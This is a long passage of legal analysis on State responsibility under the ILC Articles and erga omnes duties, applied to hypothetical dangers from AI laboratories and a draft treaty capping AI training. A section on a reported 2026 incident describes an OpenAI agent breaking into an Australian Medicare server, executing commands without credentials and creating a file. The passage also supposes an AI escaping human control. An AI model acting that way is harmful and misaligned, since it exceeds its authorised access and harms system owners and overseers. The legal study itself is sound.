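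The Court never ruled on any of the three rights. On 20 December 1974 it held, by nine votes to six, that the claims no longer had any object because France had made a binding promise to end its atmospheric tests. It reached this conclusion on its own initiative, although Australia had asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful as well as an order to stop them. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* (1974) objects to the Court's failure to decide the preliminary questions. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick* accepts that Australia might reasonably have withdrawn its case in return for a binding promise it found satisfactory, but considers what the Court did unjust. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand tried to revive its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

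The fullest discussion of who was injured therefore comes from four dissenting judges. Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, thought it self-evident that Australia had a legal interest in defending its own territory. They were more cautious about the general right to be free from tests. The Court would first have had to decide whether a customary ban existed, and then whether it gave "every State individually" a right to bring a claim. About the high seas, they found it hard to accept that Australia should be barred from even arguing that it had an individual interest, but they left the answer for the full hearing.

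Onyeama and colleagues took the same approach to damage, holding that the Court could not resolve the scientific dispute over the fallout without a full hearing, and could not decide in advance whether Australia needed to prove damage at all. Reports by Australian and New Zealand scientific bodies between 1967 and 1972 had found the fallout below the level that harms public health. In May 1973 Australian and French scientists agreed on how much fallout there was but disagreed about its biological risk. B and C could expect a similar dispute over the 2%, with the added difficulty that nobody can measure an AI risk the way they can measure fallout.

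Before 1963, Australia had not objected to atmospheric tests in the Pacific and had actively assisted in some of them. Onyeama and colleagues thought this relevant to whether a customary ban had developed, but not a reason to dismiss Australia's case at the outset. A would surely raise a similar objection against B, which runs its own AI laboratories.

All this is weak authority for C, because the four dissenting judges decided only that Australia's claims deserved a hearing. The case still shows why an individual claim could have served a wider purpose. The fallout that reached Australia came from the tests that Australia wanted to end. If the Court had prohibited France from depositing fallout on Australian territory, France could have complied only by changing or stopping the tests, which would have benefited other countries too. C has no equivalent claim in version 1, because nothing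 from the laboratory has reached it yet. In version 2, an AI agent has reached C by breaking into a server, but the break-in is not a small amount of the catastrophe in the way that fallout is a dose of radiation.

### The Medicare incident

Something close to version 2 happened in June 2026, after OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

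OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs.

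Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. These include mandatory incident reporting and a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC.

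These measures belong to Australian law. Under the ILC Articles, Australia could bring a claim only against a State, most obviously the United States, where OpenAI is based. The server was Australia's, so if the United States broke a duty to respect Australia's sovereignty or to prevent intrusions into its systems, it broke a duty owed to Australia individually. Article 42(a) would then apply, and Australia would not have to show that it was specially affected.

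Proving the breach would be much harder. Unless the US government had directed the agent's work, Australia would have to argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence over OpenAI's testing of agents, and show what American officials knew, or should have known, before 19 June. By late September, Cyprus Mail was describing several recent breaches by AI agents, so the United States would find it harder to plead ignorance after another incident.

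The slight damage is a further problem for Australia, because the prevention articles address significant physical harm and reading program files hardly qualifies. Australia could turn to the broader *Corfu Channel* principle, but it is disputed whether a harmless intrusion violates sovereignty at all. The test file helps a little, since the agent altered the server slightly as well as reading from it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of a report, states that the agent broke no current law and that Prime Minister Albanese described the hack as minor. International law has its own test of wrongfulness, so a gap in Australian criminal law would not defeat the claim, but a tribunal would probably consider Albanese's description when deciding what Australia was owed.

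If Australia established a breach, it could ask the United States to end any continuing failure of supervision, give assurances that it would prevent a repetition, and have any copied data returned or deleted. Compensation could cover the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the portal, to the extent that the breach caused it. Australia could also seek satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. A State may also claim for harm to its nationals, including intrusions on their private life, but that claim would be worth little if the agent reached no personal records. Compensation could be reduced if Australia's own negligence had contributed to the damage, and Albanese has said investigators will examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion.

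Albanese's complaint to OpenAI did not invoke the responsibility of the United States, because it was addressed to a company and made no claim against that State. The formal threshold is low, however. Article 43 requires an injured State to give notice of its claim, but the notice need not be in writing. When Nauru sued Australia over land damaged by phosphate mining, the ICJ found it sufficient that Australia knew of the claim through communications from Nauru, even though part of the evidence was press reports. A State that stays silent for too long may lose the right to claim.

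None of this would entitle Australia to demand redress for the danger that advanced AI poses to the whole world. Its injury would be the intrusion into its own systems, which did not cause the wider risk. Similarly, C in version 2 may claim as an injured State for the break-in, but the 2% chance of catastrophe existed before the agent entered its network and would remain if A apologised and paid for the repairs. To claim for that risk, C must show a separate breach, and it then faces the same obstacles as in version 1.

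A might have caused both the break-in and the dangerous training run by the same omission, such as having no law on the testing of AI systems. C could then argue that A must pass such a law to end the breach, and the law would also make other countries safer. This argument covers only the failure that led to the break-in. Rules that keep agents off foreign networks might not affect the training run, and C could not have the run stopped merely because an agent had read C's files.

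The break-in would not give C a pretext for sabotage either. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury suffered, and disabling a major training run in response to a brief intrusion into a statistics portal would be very hard to defend. C could cite the break-in as evidence that A supervises its laboratory poorly, but so could B, which was not hacked.

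## When a breach injures every State at once

In version 1, C cannot show that State A's laboratory threatens it more than it threatens other countries, and in version 2, C can claim only for the break-in. Article 42(b)(ii), on interdependent obligations, would avoid both problems if it applied. An obligation is interdependent if each State performs it on condition that all the others do. For the article to apply, the breach must also be of a kind "radically to change the position of all the other States" with respect to their further performance.

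In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) gives a disarmament treaty and a treaty that creates a nuclear-free zone as examples of treaties whose breach injures every other party. If one party secretly arms itself, the others are left keeping a promise that made sense only if everyone kept it. They are all injured, even if the breach affects them equally and none has a loss that a tribunal could value in money. Each may demand in its own right that the wrongdoer stop and restore the earlier situation.

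### From treaty law to State responsibility

The idea comes from the law of treaties, where it helped decide when one party's breach allows the others to stop performing. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, then the Commission's rapporteur on treaties, argued that the answer depends on the kind of treaty. Many treaties exchange benefits, so if A stops admitting C's airlines, C may stop admitting A's. Under a human rights treaty, however, a State may not torture its prisoners just because another State has tortured its own. Fitzmaurice called such treaties integral, and under his scheme one party's breach did not release the others from their obligations. He called a treaty interdependent if its force depended on everyone taking part, and gave disarmament as an example.

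The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 adopted the idea in Article 60(2)(c). If ten States agree to give up a type of missile and one of them cheats, another may want to rearm to protect itself. But its new missiles would also break its promise to the other eight. Article 60(2)(c) therefore allows it to suspend the treaty towards everyone. The breach must be material, and the treaty must be of a kind where a material breach radically changes every party's position as to further performance. The Commission's commentary says that a party may terminate or suspend such a treaty, but Article 60(2)(c) mentions only suspension.

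Willem Riphagen, one of the later rapporteurs on State responsibility, discussed Article 60 in a United Nations report and distinguished the radical change in each party's position from the collective interest that lets the innocent parties end a treaty by unanimous agreement. The Commission's 1996 draft articles on responsibility gave this distinction less weight. Under draft Article 40, a State was injured if a breach of a multilateral treaty necessarily affected its rights or its performance under the treaty, or if the breach infringed a right the treaty expressly created to protect the parties' collective interests.

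In his third report, in 2000, James Crawford, the last rapporteur, separated States whose own performance depended on the wrongdoer's from States with only a collective interest. The first group remained injured States, while the second was covered by what became Article 48. Tams (2002), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, describes the result as a differentiated regime of injury. The final text of Article 42(b)(ii) is also stricter than the 1996 wording because it requires a radical change.

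### Danger to everyone and the reason to perform

A breach can endanger every State without giving any of them a reason to stop performing. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe, other governments still saw reason to keep their own reactors safe. They negotiated new treaties on notification and assistance that year, and one on nuclear safety in 1994. A State that carelessly let a pathogen escape from a laboratory would also put every country in danger, and would if anything give the others more reason to secure their own laboratories.

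The International Law Commission's Antarctic example shows the reverse. Article 4 of the Antarctic Treaty bars new territorial claims while the treaty is in force. If one party claimed an unclaimed part of the continent, nobody would be in physical danger. But the other parties have held back their own claims on the understanding that everyone would, and they could no longer rely on that. According to the Commission, all of them are injured and may seek annulment of the claim and assurances that the breach will not be repeated.

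A breach meets the test in Article 42(b)(ii) if it removes the other parties' reason to perform, but not if it only endangers them. These effects are easy to confuse because a secret rearmament programme both threatens the other parties and makes it unsafe for them to stay disarmed.

### A cap on AI training

The treaty in version 3 resembles a disarmament treaty. B keeps its training runs below the cap and gives up whatever advantage a larger run might bring because A has promised to do the same. If A exceeds the cap by a wide margin, B can no longer rely on the bargain and is therefore injured.

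C has the better argument that the breach injures it, as long as it is a party to the treaty. A would object that the breach cannot have changed C's position, because C has no AI industry, never planned a large training run and has no more reason to attempt one now. But the Commission describes these as duties whose breach affects every other State "per se", whether or not it particularly affects any of them. C has also given up the option of building a large datacentre or hosting a foreign company that wants to escape the cap. A small country in a nuclear-free zone is in much the same position, since it may never have had the means to build a bomb.

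The size of the breach also matters. The Commission wanted Article 42(b)(ii) to remain narrow and warned that, even under a suitable treaty, not every breach undermines performance by all the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI, gives figures that help show the difference. Its proposed treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

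Suppose A exceeds the cap by 1% because of an accounting error. At that rate of progress, better algorithms would let the other parties match A's model without exceeding the cap after about three days. If A instead uses 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, they would need a little over four years, and probably longer if the treaty also restricted research on algorithms, as the draft does. The small overrun is still a breach, but it hardly gives B a reason to abandon the cap, whereas the large one might. A refusal to admit inspectors could be as serious as the large overrun even if A had stayed within the cap, because B could not verify that it had.

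Article 42(b)(ii) can apply even if the other parties keep performing the treaty after a serious breach. Arms treaties often survive such breaches. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, did not collapse when North Korea left it and acquired nuclear weapons. The Commission expected that the other parties might prefer continued performance to suspension, and might therefore want cessation and restitution most of all.

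This is particularly true of C. If B suspended the treaty and resumed large training runs, C would face two dangerous programs instead of one. C would do better to demand that A stop the run, delete the resulting model and open its datacentres to inspection. Deletion would not fully restore the earlier situation, because A's researchers would remember what they had learned.

### Whether B's duty depends on A's

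In version 1 there is no treaty, so B and C must rely on the customary duty of prevention. The lack of a treaty does not by itself defeat their claim, because the International Law Commission accepts that interdependent obligations can arise outside treaties, although it says they usually arise under treaties establishing particular regimes. B would have to show that its duty to regulate its own laboratories depends on A regulating A's.

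Suppose B has a laboratory as dangerous as A's, and the two risks are independent. If both governments let their laboratories go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If B stops its own, the chance falls to 2%, so B can remove almost half the danger even if A does nothing. B therefore still has the reason to regulate that it had before A's breach.

B could answer that this ignores the race, because if A is going to build superintelligence anyway, B would sacrifice its position by holding back and only delay the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives this some support. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the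 next competitor caught up. B could also rely on the Commission's description of interdependent duties as ones where each party's performance is "effectively conditioned" on that of the others. The word "effectively" suggests that the condition may lie in the facts and need not appear in any text.

This is a good argument for a treaty, but a weak one for reading such a condition into the existing duty. The duty of prevention requires B to take due care over activities under its own control, and A's carelessness does not reduce the danger from B's laboratory. B can license and test its systems without leaving the race. If B fails to do so, C may complain about B as well as A, and it would be odd if B could answer C by citing a breach that C had no part in. B's argument would also let each government use another's negligence to justify its own, which would weaken the duty most when several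 dangerous programs were under way.

C's claim is even weaker, because C has no laboratories and A's breach barely changes what C must do. In version 1, A has endangered every State but has probably not injured any of them under Article 42(b)(ii).

### Wording that would make the duties interdependent

A treaty could create the condition that customary law lacks, but not every treaty on dangerous AI would do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty whose preamble recognises that the agreement's stability depends on being able to verify that all parties comply. The accompanying explanation adds that a halt must extend to all countries, because otherwise the less cautious ones will continue. Both passages suggest that each party's restraint depends on everyone else's.

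Other parts of the draft suggest an absolute duty. The preamble begins by expressing alarm that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. In Article I, each party promises, without any stated condition, not to develop it and to prevent others within its jurisdiction from doing so. If the purpose is to prevent extinction, an illegal project in A gives B no reason to start a second. A could therefore argue that its breach, however dangerous, does not weaken the other parties' reasons to comply.

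The draft's precedents do not settle the matter either. The draft models its preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. That protocol exists largely to spare people from permanent blindness, and an army still has that reason not to blind enemy soldiers even if another army does so. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws on both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the better model for an interdependent bargain, since all its parties give up the same weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five parties keep their nuclear weapons.

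Drafters who want to make every party an injured State should say so in the operative text. A clause could read:

> Each Party accepts the limits on training relying on every other Party to observe them. A training run above the prohibited threshold, or a refusal of inspection that prevents verification of that threshold, radically changes the position of every other Party with respect to the further performance of its obligations.

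The clause lists the breaches that injure every State, so a late report or a trivial overrun of the limits would not count. If the treaty entered into force only after the United States and China had both ratified it, that would be further evidence that neither accepted the limits without the other.

A clause that makes every party an injured State under Article 42(b)(ii) would also help each of them to suspend the treaty under Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention, and a single violation could then restart the race. But Article 60 yields to any provision in the treaty on what happens after a breach. The parties could therefore agree that each of them may claim as an injured State, but that none may exceed the cap in response unless a joint body has authorised it. Article I of the 2025 draft already commits the parties to a dispute resolution process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective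 Actions", so a limit on suspension would fit the draft's approach.

### The argument that harm to the global commons injures everyone

Urs suggests that harm to the global commons might injure every State, which would give interdependent obligations a larger role outside arms control. She limits this suggestion to certain breaches, and criticises the ICJ's climate opinion for relying on Article 48 without mentioning Article 42(b)(ii). Her earlier paper, *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations'* (Urs 2024), examined how States may invoke responsibility for breaches of this kind.

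The Commission's commentary gives her some support. Article 42(b)(ii) refers only to the further performance of the obligation, but the commentary also mentions a radical effect on "the enjoyment of the rights" of all the other States. If that were enough, a State that poisoned a large part of the high seas might injure every State entitled to fish or sail there. Equal harm to all of them would not rule this out, because the Commission expressly allows for it.

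On the other hand, a sentence in the commentary cannot easily broaden the article it explains, and this one appears in a passage about keeping Article 42(b)(ii) narrow. The International Law Commission also observed that the older term "integral" had caused confusion because people applied it to human rights and environmental duties, which States do not owe on an "all or nothing" basis. For example, if one large country emits more than it should, cuts by other countries still reduce eventual warming, so those countries still have a reason to make them.

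The structure of the Articles also counts against a broad reading. Jackson and Paddeu explain that Article 48 allows a non-injured State to seek reparation for others because a wrongdoer might otherwise escape its duty to make reparation when no State is individually injured, as may happen with some climate duties. If harm to the commons always injured every State, there would be no such cases for Article 48 to cover. It would also be surprising for Urs to favour giving every government the rights of an injured State, since she criticises the Court for opening standing so widely without requiring injury.

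But Urs refers only to certain breaches, and she may well be right about those. Suppose that several countries limit their catches so that a fish stock on the high seas can recover, and one fleet then takes so much that the stock collapses. The others' restraint no longer protects anything, so the breach meets the test even though the duty is environmental, because the test depends on how the breach affects performance.

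An AI program could have a similar effect if a system escaped human control and nobody could recall it. Rules for B's laboratories might then protect no one, just as catch limits are useless once the fish are gone. A's failure to prevent the escape would have radically changed every other State's position, and B and C could both claim to be injured. But in version 1, the system has not escaped and B's precautions still reduce the danger. B and C could therefore make this argument only after the disaster they wanted to prevent.

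## Duties owed to the international community since Barcelona Traction

Even if A has injured nobody in version 1, C can invoke A's responsibility under Article 48(1)(b) if A owed the broken duty to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call such duties obligations erga omnes, Latin for "towards all". The ICJ gave the term its modern meaning in Barcelona Traction in 1970, four years after it dismissed the claims of two governments that wanted to defend a general interest in South West Africa, now Namibia.

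### Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa

After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa (now Namibia), a former German colony, and promote the well-being of its people. South Africa imposed apartheid there. On 4 November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, brought cases against South Africa at the International Court of Justice. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966) describes the dispute as being about whether the mandate still existed, what duties South Africa had under it, and whether South Africa had performed them. Neither Ethiopia nor Liberia claimed that South Africa had harmed it or its citizens.

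The Court accepted jurisdiction in December 1962. But on 18 July 1966, after hearing argument on the substance, it dismissed both cases because the applicants had no legal right or interest in the subject matter. *The South West Africa Cases*, a law journal's note on the litigation, calls the dismissal surprising. The judges had split seven to seven, so the President's casting vote decided the outcome.

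In the 1966 *South West Africa* judgment, the majority of the International Court of Justice divided South Africa's mandate over the territory into two sets of provisions. Some gave each member of the League of Nations rights for its own citizens, such as the right of its missionaries to enter the territory. The rest governed South Africa's treatment of the inhabitants, and the majority held that South Africa owed those duties to the League as an institution. The League had dissolved in 1946, so no State could enforce them in court. The majority accepted this result because a right does not exist merely because it would be desirable. In its view, Ethiopia and Liberia were asking for the equivalent of an *actio popularis*, an action that any member of a community may bring to protect a public interest. Some national legal systems allowed such actions, but international law at the time did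 not.

The ruling angered many governments in Africa and Asia. In a debate recorded by AALCO, a legal consultative organisation of Asian and African States, Pakistan's delegate said his government was "thoroughly disappointed". In October 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated.

The majority accepted that a State may have a legal interest in something intangible, even without material loss, as long as a text or rule of law clearly gives that interest to the State claiming it. Under this approach, C would need a rule that gave it, as an individual State, a right to have A's laboratory carefully supervised.

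### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The dispute in the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970) was financial. According to the judgment, the company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War began. The war interrupted interest payments on the company's bonds, and Spain later refused to release the foreign currency needed to resume payments on the sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spanish bondholders asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so within three days. Trustees then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, created new ones, and sold them in 1952 to a newly formed Spanish company.

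Belgium claimed compensation, arguing that Belgians owned 88% of the shares, and lost by fifteen votes to one. The Court reasoned that Spain's measures had affected the shareholders' interests but infringed only the company's rights. The company was Canadian, so the right to claim belonged to Canada, and Belgium did not acquire it when Canada stopped pursuing it. The size of the Belgian stake made no difference, because the same argument would have allowed any State to sue if one of its citizens owned a single share.

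In paragraph 33 of Barcelona Traction, the Court drew an "essential distinction" between duties owed to another State in the field of diplomatic protection, where a government takes up the claims of its own citizens, and duties owed to the international community as a whole. Given "the importance of the rights involved" in the second group, all States have a legal interest in protecting those rights. Paragraph 34 gives as examples the duties that derive from the outlawing of aggression and genocide, and from the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and from racial discrimination, which Ethiopia and Liberia had complained of in 1960.

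A "legal interest" is one that the law itself recognises. The phrase can be confusing in Barcelona Traction, which rejects Belgium's claim because Belgium had only an interest. The shareholders' interest was economic, and the law did not protect it against this kind of loss. C's fear of A's laboratory is likewise an unprotected interest unless A has broken a duty that it also owes to C.

The Court did not need paragraphs 33 and 34 to reject Belgium's claim. Nobody had accused Spain of aggression, genocide or slavery, and Belgium was claiming for Belgian shareholders. The passage is therefore an obiter dictum, which carries less authority than the reasoning that decides a case. But it soon had some influence. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, four judges acknowledged in a joint dissent that the *actio popularis* was controversial, but thought that *Barcelona Traction* made the question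 a proper one to argue before the Court.

In paragraph 91 of the same judgment, however, the International Court of Justice says that human rights instruments at the universal level do not enable States to protect victims "irrespective of their nationality". It contrasts them with the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows any party to complain about another whoever the victim is. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 34. Perhaps the Court meant that all States have a legal interest in basic human rights but that the treaties of the time gave them no means of suing. Or paragraph 91, which deals with denial of justice in the courts, may concern ordinary human rights, while paragraph 34 concerns only the most basic ones.

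In paragraph 91 of Barcelona Traction, the Court stated that universal human rights instruments do not entitle States to protect victims regardless of their nationality, but it did not say which instruments it meant. The two main UN human rights covenants did not enter into force until 1976, and the ICJ has since allowed uninjured parties to sue under two other universal treaties, on torture and genocide. Paragraph 91 is therefore weaker than it was, but State A could still cite it if State C complained that A was endangering A's own citizens.

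### Article 48(1)(b)

The International Law Commission turned the remark into a rule in Article 48(1)(b), which allows any State other than an injured State to invoke responsibility if the duty breached "is owed to the international community as a whole". According to the commentary, this provision is meant to give effect to *Barcelona Traction*. Every State is by definition a member of the international community, so C would not have to show any further connection with the breach. It could also act alone, without waiting for the United Nations or for B.

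In *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, a 2025 proposal to the Commission, Asada recalls that the Commission's 1996 draft articles went further and included a category of "international crime", a breach of a duty essential for protecting fundamental interests of the international community. Such a crime would have injured all other States. The draft's examples included massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas, so an argument that A had injured every State by endangering the whole world would have had some basis in the text. The Commission abandoned the category, and under the final Articles a breach of a duty owed to the international community does not in itself make every other State an injured State.

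Article 48 rested on little practice when the Commission adopted it, and Crawford, its rapporteur, later admitted that its basis was more "a priori" than established practice. The Commission also declined to list the duties that a State owes to the international community, partly because the list would change over time and partly because compiling it would have meant addressing the primary rules. A State that invokes Article 48(1)(b) must therefore show that the duty in question is owed to the international community as a whole.

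### Peremptory norms

One way to show that a State owes a duty to the international community as a whole is to show that the duty arises from a peremptory norm, also called *jus cogens*. This is a rule so fundamental that States cannot agree to set it aside, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with one is void. The prohibition of genocide is an example. In 2022, the International Law Commission concluded that all peremptory norms give rise to duties owed to the international community as a whole, known as obligations *erga omnes*.

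An obligation erga omnes need not derive from a peremptory norm. States may not contract out of a peremptory norm, while the erga omnes character of a duty determines who may complain when a State breaks it. Some scholars doubt that the difference has much practical effect. Asada quotes Bruno Simma, who wrote in 1994 that it was hard to think of an obligation erga omnes that did not also derive from a peremptory norm, and Antonio Cassese, who thought that the two categories coincided completely. The Commission disagreed in 2022, citing as a counterexample certain rules on common spaces, particularly those managed as the common heritage of humanity. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already described duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed as having an erga omnes character.

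Suppose that States A and B agree to tolerate each other's dangerous laboratories. If the duty of prevention were peremptory, their agreement would be void. If it were only an obligation erga omnes, A and B might be able to waive their complaints against each other, but not those of a third State, C. Because C would have a claim either way, it does not need to argue that careful supervision of laboratories ranks alongside the prohibition of genocide.

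The consequences for other States may also differ. For serious breaches of peremptory norms, Articles 40 and 41 require all States to cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, and forbid them to recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it. Article 48 requires nothing of other States, and it applies to minor breaches as well as serious ones.

### How to identify a duty owed to everyone

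If a duty does not arise from a peremptory norm, lawyers need another way to tell whether a State owes it to everyone. Jackson and Paddeu identify three considerations in the ICJ's case law: the importance of the rights involved, a common interest in compliance, and the fact that some duties cannot be performed towards one State at a time. The Court has combined them in different ways without ranking them.

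The importance test comes from paragraph 33 of *Barcelona Traction*. Genocide plainly passes the test, while a trade concession does not. If A promises C a lower tariff on wheat and then breaks the promise, C's farmers may lose a lot of money, but nobody's basic rights are at stake. Between these extremes the test gives little guidance. Urs asks whether the Court has in mind the rights of States, groups or individuals. It is also unclear how important the rights have to be. If only peremptory norms were important enough, the duty to protect the deep seabed would not count. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, one of the Commission's rapporteurs on State responsibility, rejected the test for a similar reason. He thought that importance distinguished peremptory norms, and that legal indivisibility distinguished obligations erga omnes.

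Under the common-interest test, a duty is owed to the international community if that community shares a concern that every State should comply. *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law* (2005), a resolution adopted in Kraków by the Institut de Droit International, defines such duties by the international community's "common values" and its concern that States comply, and any State may therefore act on a breach. According to the preamble, there is wide consensus on five examples: the prohibitions of aggression and genocide, and duties concerning basic human rights, self-determination and the environment of common spaces. The last of these goes beyond the 1970 list.

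Genocide passes this test too, but the test does not easily exclude the tariff. Trading nations could say they all want tariff promises kept, because a breach makes every other promise less reliable. Jackson and Paddeu quote Crawford, who asked which international obligations are not in some sense established to protect a collective interest. The Institute's reference to common values helps, since the price of C's wheat hardly expresses one, but it raises the question of importance again in other words. The Institute's definition also ends with the conclusion lawyers want to reach, that all States may act.

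Jackson and Paddeu trace the remaining test to Christian Tams, who calls it a structural approach. The test is whether State A could perform the duty towards State B while breaking it towards State C. A can easily do this with tariffs, by charging C's exporters more than B's, but not with the duty not to commit genocide against its own people, because it cannot perform that duty separately for each foreign government. The test also has a practical justification, since if only an injured State could complain about a breach of such a duty, often nobody could. The majority in *South West Africa* refused to fill this gap, and the ICJ has since relied on the same gap when allowing claims under treaties.

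The structural test excludes trade concessions more clearly than the other tests do, but it does not fit the Court's own examples. State A can invade State C without attacking State B, yet aggression comes first on the Court's 1970 list. The test may also admit duties that are too trivial. If a treaty requires each party to send an annual report to a secretariat, a party that sends none fails all the others equally, but few lawyers would consider that a matter for the entire world.

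| Test | Genocide against a State's own people | A tariff cut promised to C | Testing a dangerous technology at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the rights | Passes | Fails | Probably passes if many lives are at risk |
| Common interest in compliance | Passes | Probably fails, but the test does not clearly show why | Depends on evidence that States share the concern |
| No separate performance towards each State | Passes | Fails | Passes if the harm could reach every State |

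The hard case is a State that tests a dangerous technology, such as an engineered pathogen, inside its own borders. The lives at stake are as important as those in the examples the Court gave in 1970, but those examples are largely prohibitions on deliberate abuse, and the testing State may only have been careless. It would argue that a duty to be careful does not become fundamental because an accident could be terrible. Its opponents would answer that victims have the same right to life whether the harm is deliberate or careless. They probably have the better argument when the possible death toll is very high, though the Court has never specified a threshold.

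Under the Institute's formula, the common-interest test requires evidence of a concern for compliance as well as a shared interest, such as avoiding a pandemic. States show that concern through their statements and the treaties they sign, as many did by joining the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests. No such record exists when a technology is new. Governments may also want its benefits or run similar experiments themselves, and the testing State would cite their conduct as proof that no shared concern exists.

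Under the structural test, whether a State owes a duty to all others depends on how far the harm could spread. If an experiment could poison only a river that two countries share, the testing State owes its neighbour a duty that it does not owe to a country on another continent. If the harm could spread everywhere, the same safeguards protect every State or none. To defeat C's argument under Article 42(a) that A owed it an individual duty, A had to argue that the supervision of its laboratory is indivisible among the States it protects. But under the structural test, that indivisibility is the reason for saying that A owes the duty to all of them. A could avoid this conclusion only by arguing that it owes no duty about such risks at all, or that indivisibility is not enough without important rights or a shared concern.

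The closest real dispute about a dangerous technology that States keep at home concerned nuclear weapons. De Wet recounts in *Invoking obligations erga omnes in the twenty-first century* that the Marshall Islands brought cases in April 2014 against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. It relied on customary law as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India and Pakistan have never joined. Against the United Kingdom, it claimed both as an injured and as a non-injured State. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found no dispute between the parties, so it never considered who could complain. C could also claim both as an injured and as a non-injured State, and if a court rejected one claim, C could still rely on the other.

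### The advisory opinions of 2004, 2019 and 2024

Since 1970 the ICJ has added to its list of these duties mainly through advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies and do not bind States. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, it included certain duties under the laws of war and the duty to respect the Palestinian people's right to self-determination. It had already called self-determination a right erga omnes in the *East Timor* case. The *Chagos* opinion of 2019 applied the duty to respect self-determination to the islands that Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. The 2024 opinion on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory added the prohibition on acquiring territory by force and certain human rights duties.

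All these duties concern how governments treat peoples, territory or civilians, and none requires a State to guard against accidents. The first real help for C came in July 2025, when the ICJ held that States owe the international community as a whole a duty to protect the climate system. Urs reads that opinion as suggesting that a common interest in compliance may now be enough on its own.

In its earlier opinions, the Court also identified duties for other States. In 2004 it cited "the character and the importance of the rights and obligations involved" and concluded that all States must not recognise the situation created by the wall or help maintain it. In 2019 it said that all UN members must cooperate with the United Nations to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius. In 2024 it extended the duty of non-recognition to international organisations, including the United Nations.

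Several judges thought the Court had confused two ideas by basing third States' duties on the erga omnes character of the obligations breached. Rosalyn Higgins objected in 2004 that *Barcelona Traction* was about who may bring a case and had nothing to do with imposing duties on third States. In 2024 Dire Tladi, formerly the Commission's rapporteur on peremptory norms, argued that such duties follow from a norm's peremptory status. He warned that the Court's approach could extend them to breaches concerning common spaces. Sarah Cleveland disagreed and thought erga omnes character was the correct basis.

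The disagreement between Cleveland and Tladi could matter to States that trade with A. Suppose A owes everyone a duty to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, but the duty is not peremptory. On Cleveland's view, a State that sells A the chips for its laboratory might be helping to maintain an unlawful situation. On Tladi's view it would not be, at least under this rule, because A's breach gives other States a right to complain but no duty to stop trading. Tladi's view fits the Articles better, since only Articles 40 and 41 impose such duties and both refer to peremptory norms. Even on Cleveland's view, an unsafe training run is less obviously a "situation" that others can recognise or maintain than an occupation is.

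### The International Law Commission's plan

In 2025 the Commission placed obligations erga omnes on its long-term programme of work, which means it considers the topic suitable for study but has not committed to a start date. Asada, who proposed the topic, wants the Commission to settle how to identify these obligations and what follows when a State breaks one, and to explain how they relate to peremptory norms and interdependent obligations. The existing commentary gives nuclear-free zone treaties as an example both of duties whose breach injures every party and of duties that uninjured parties may enforce under Article 48.

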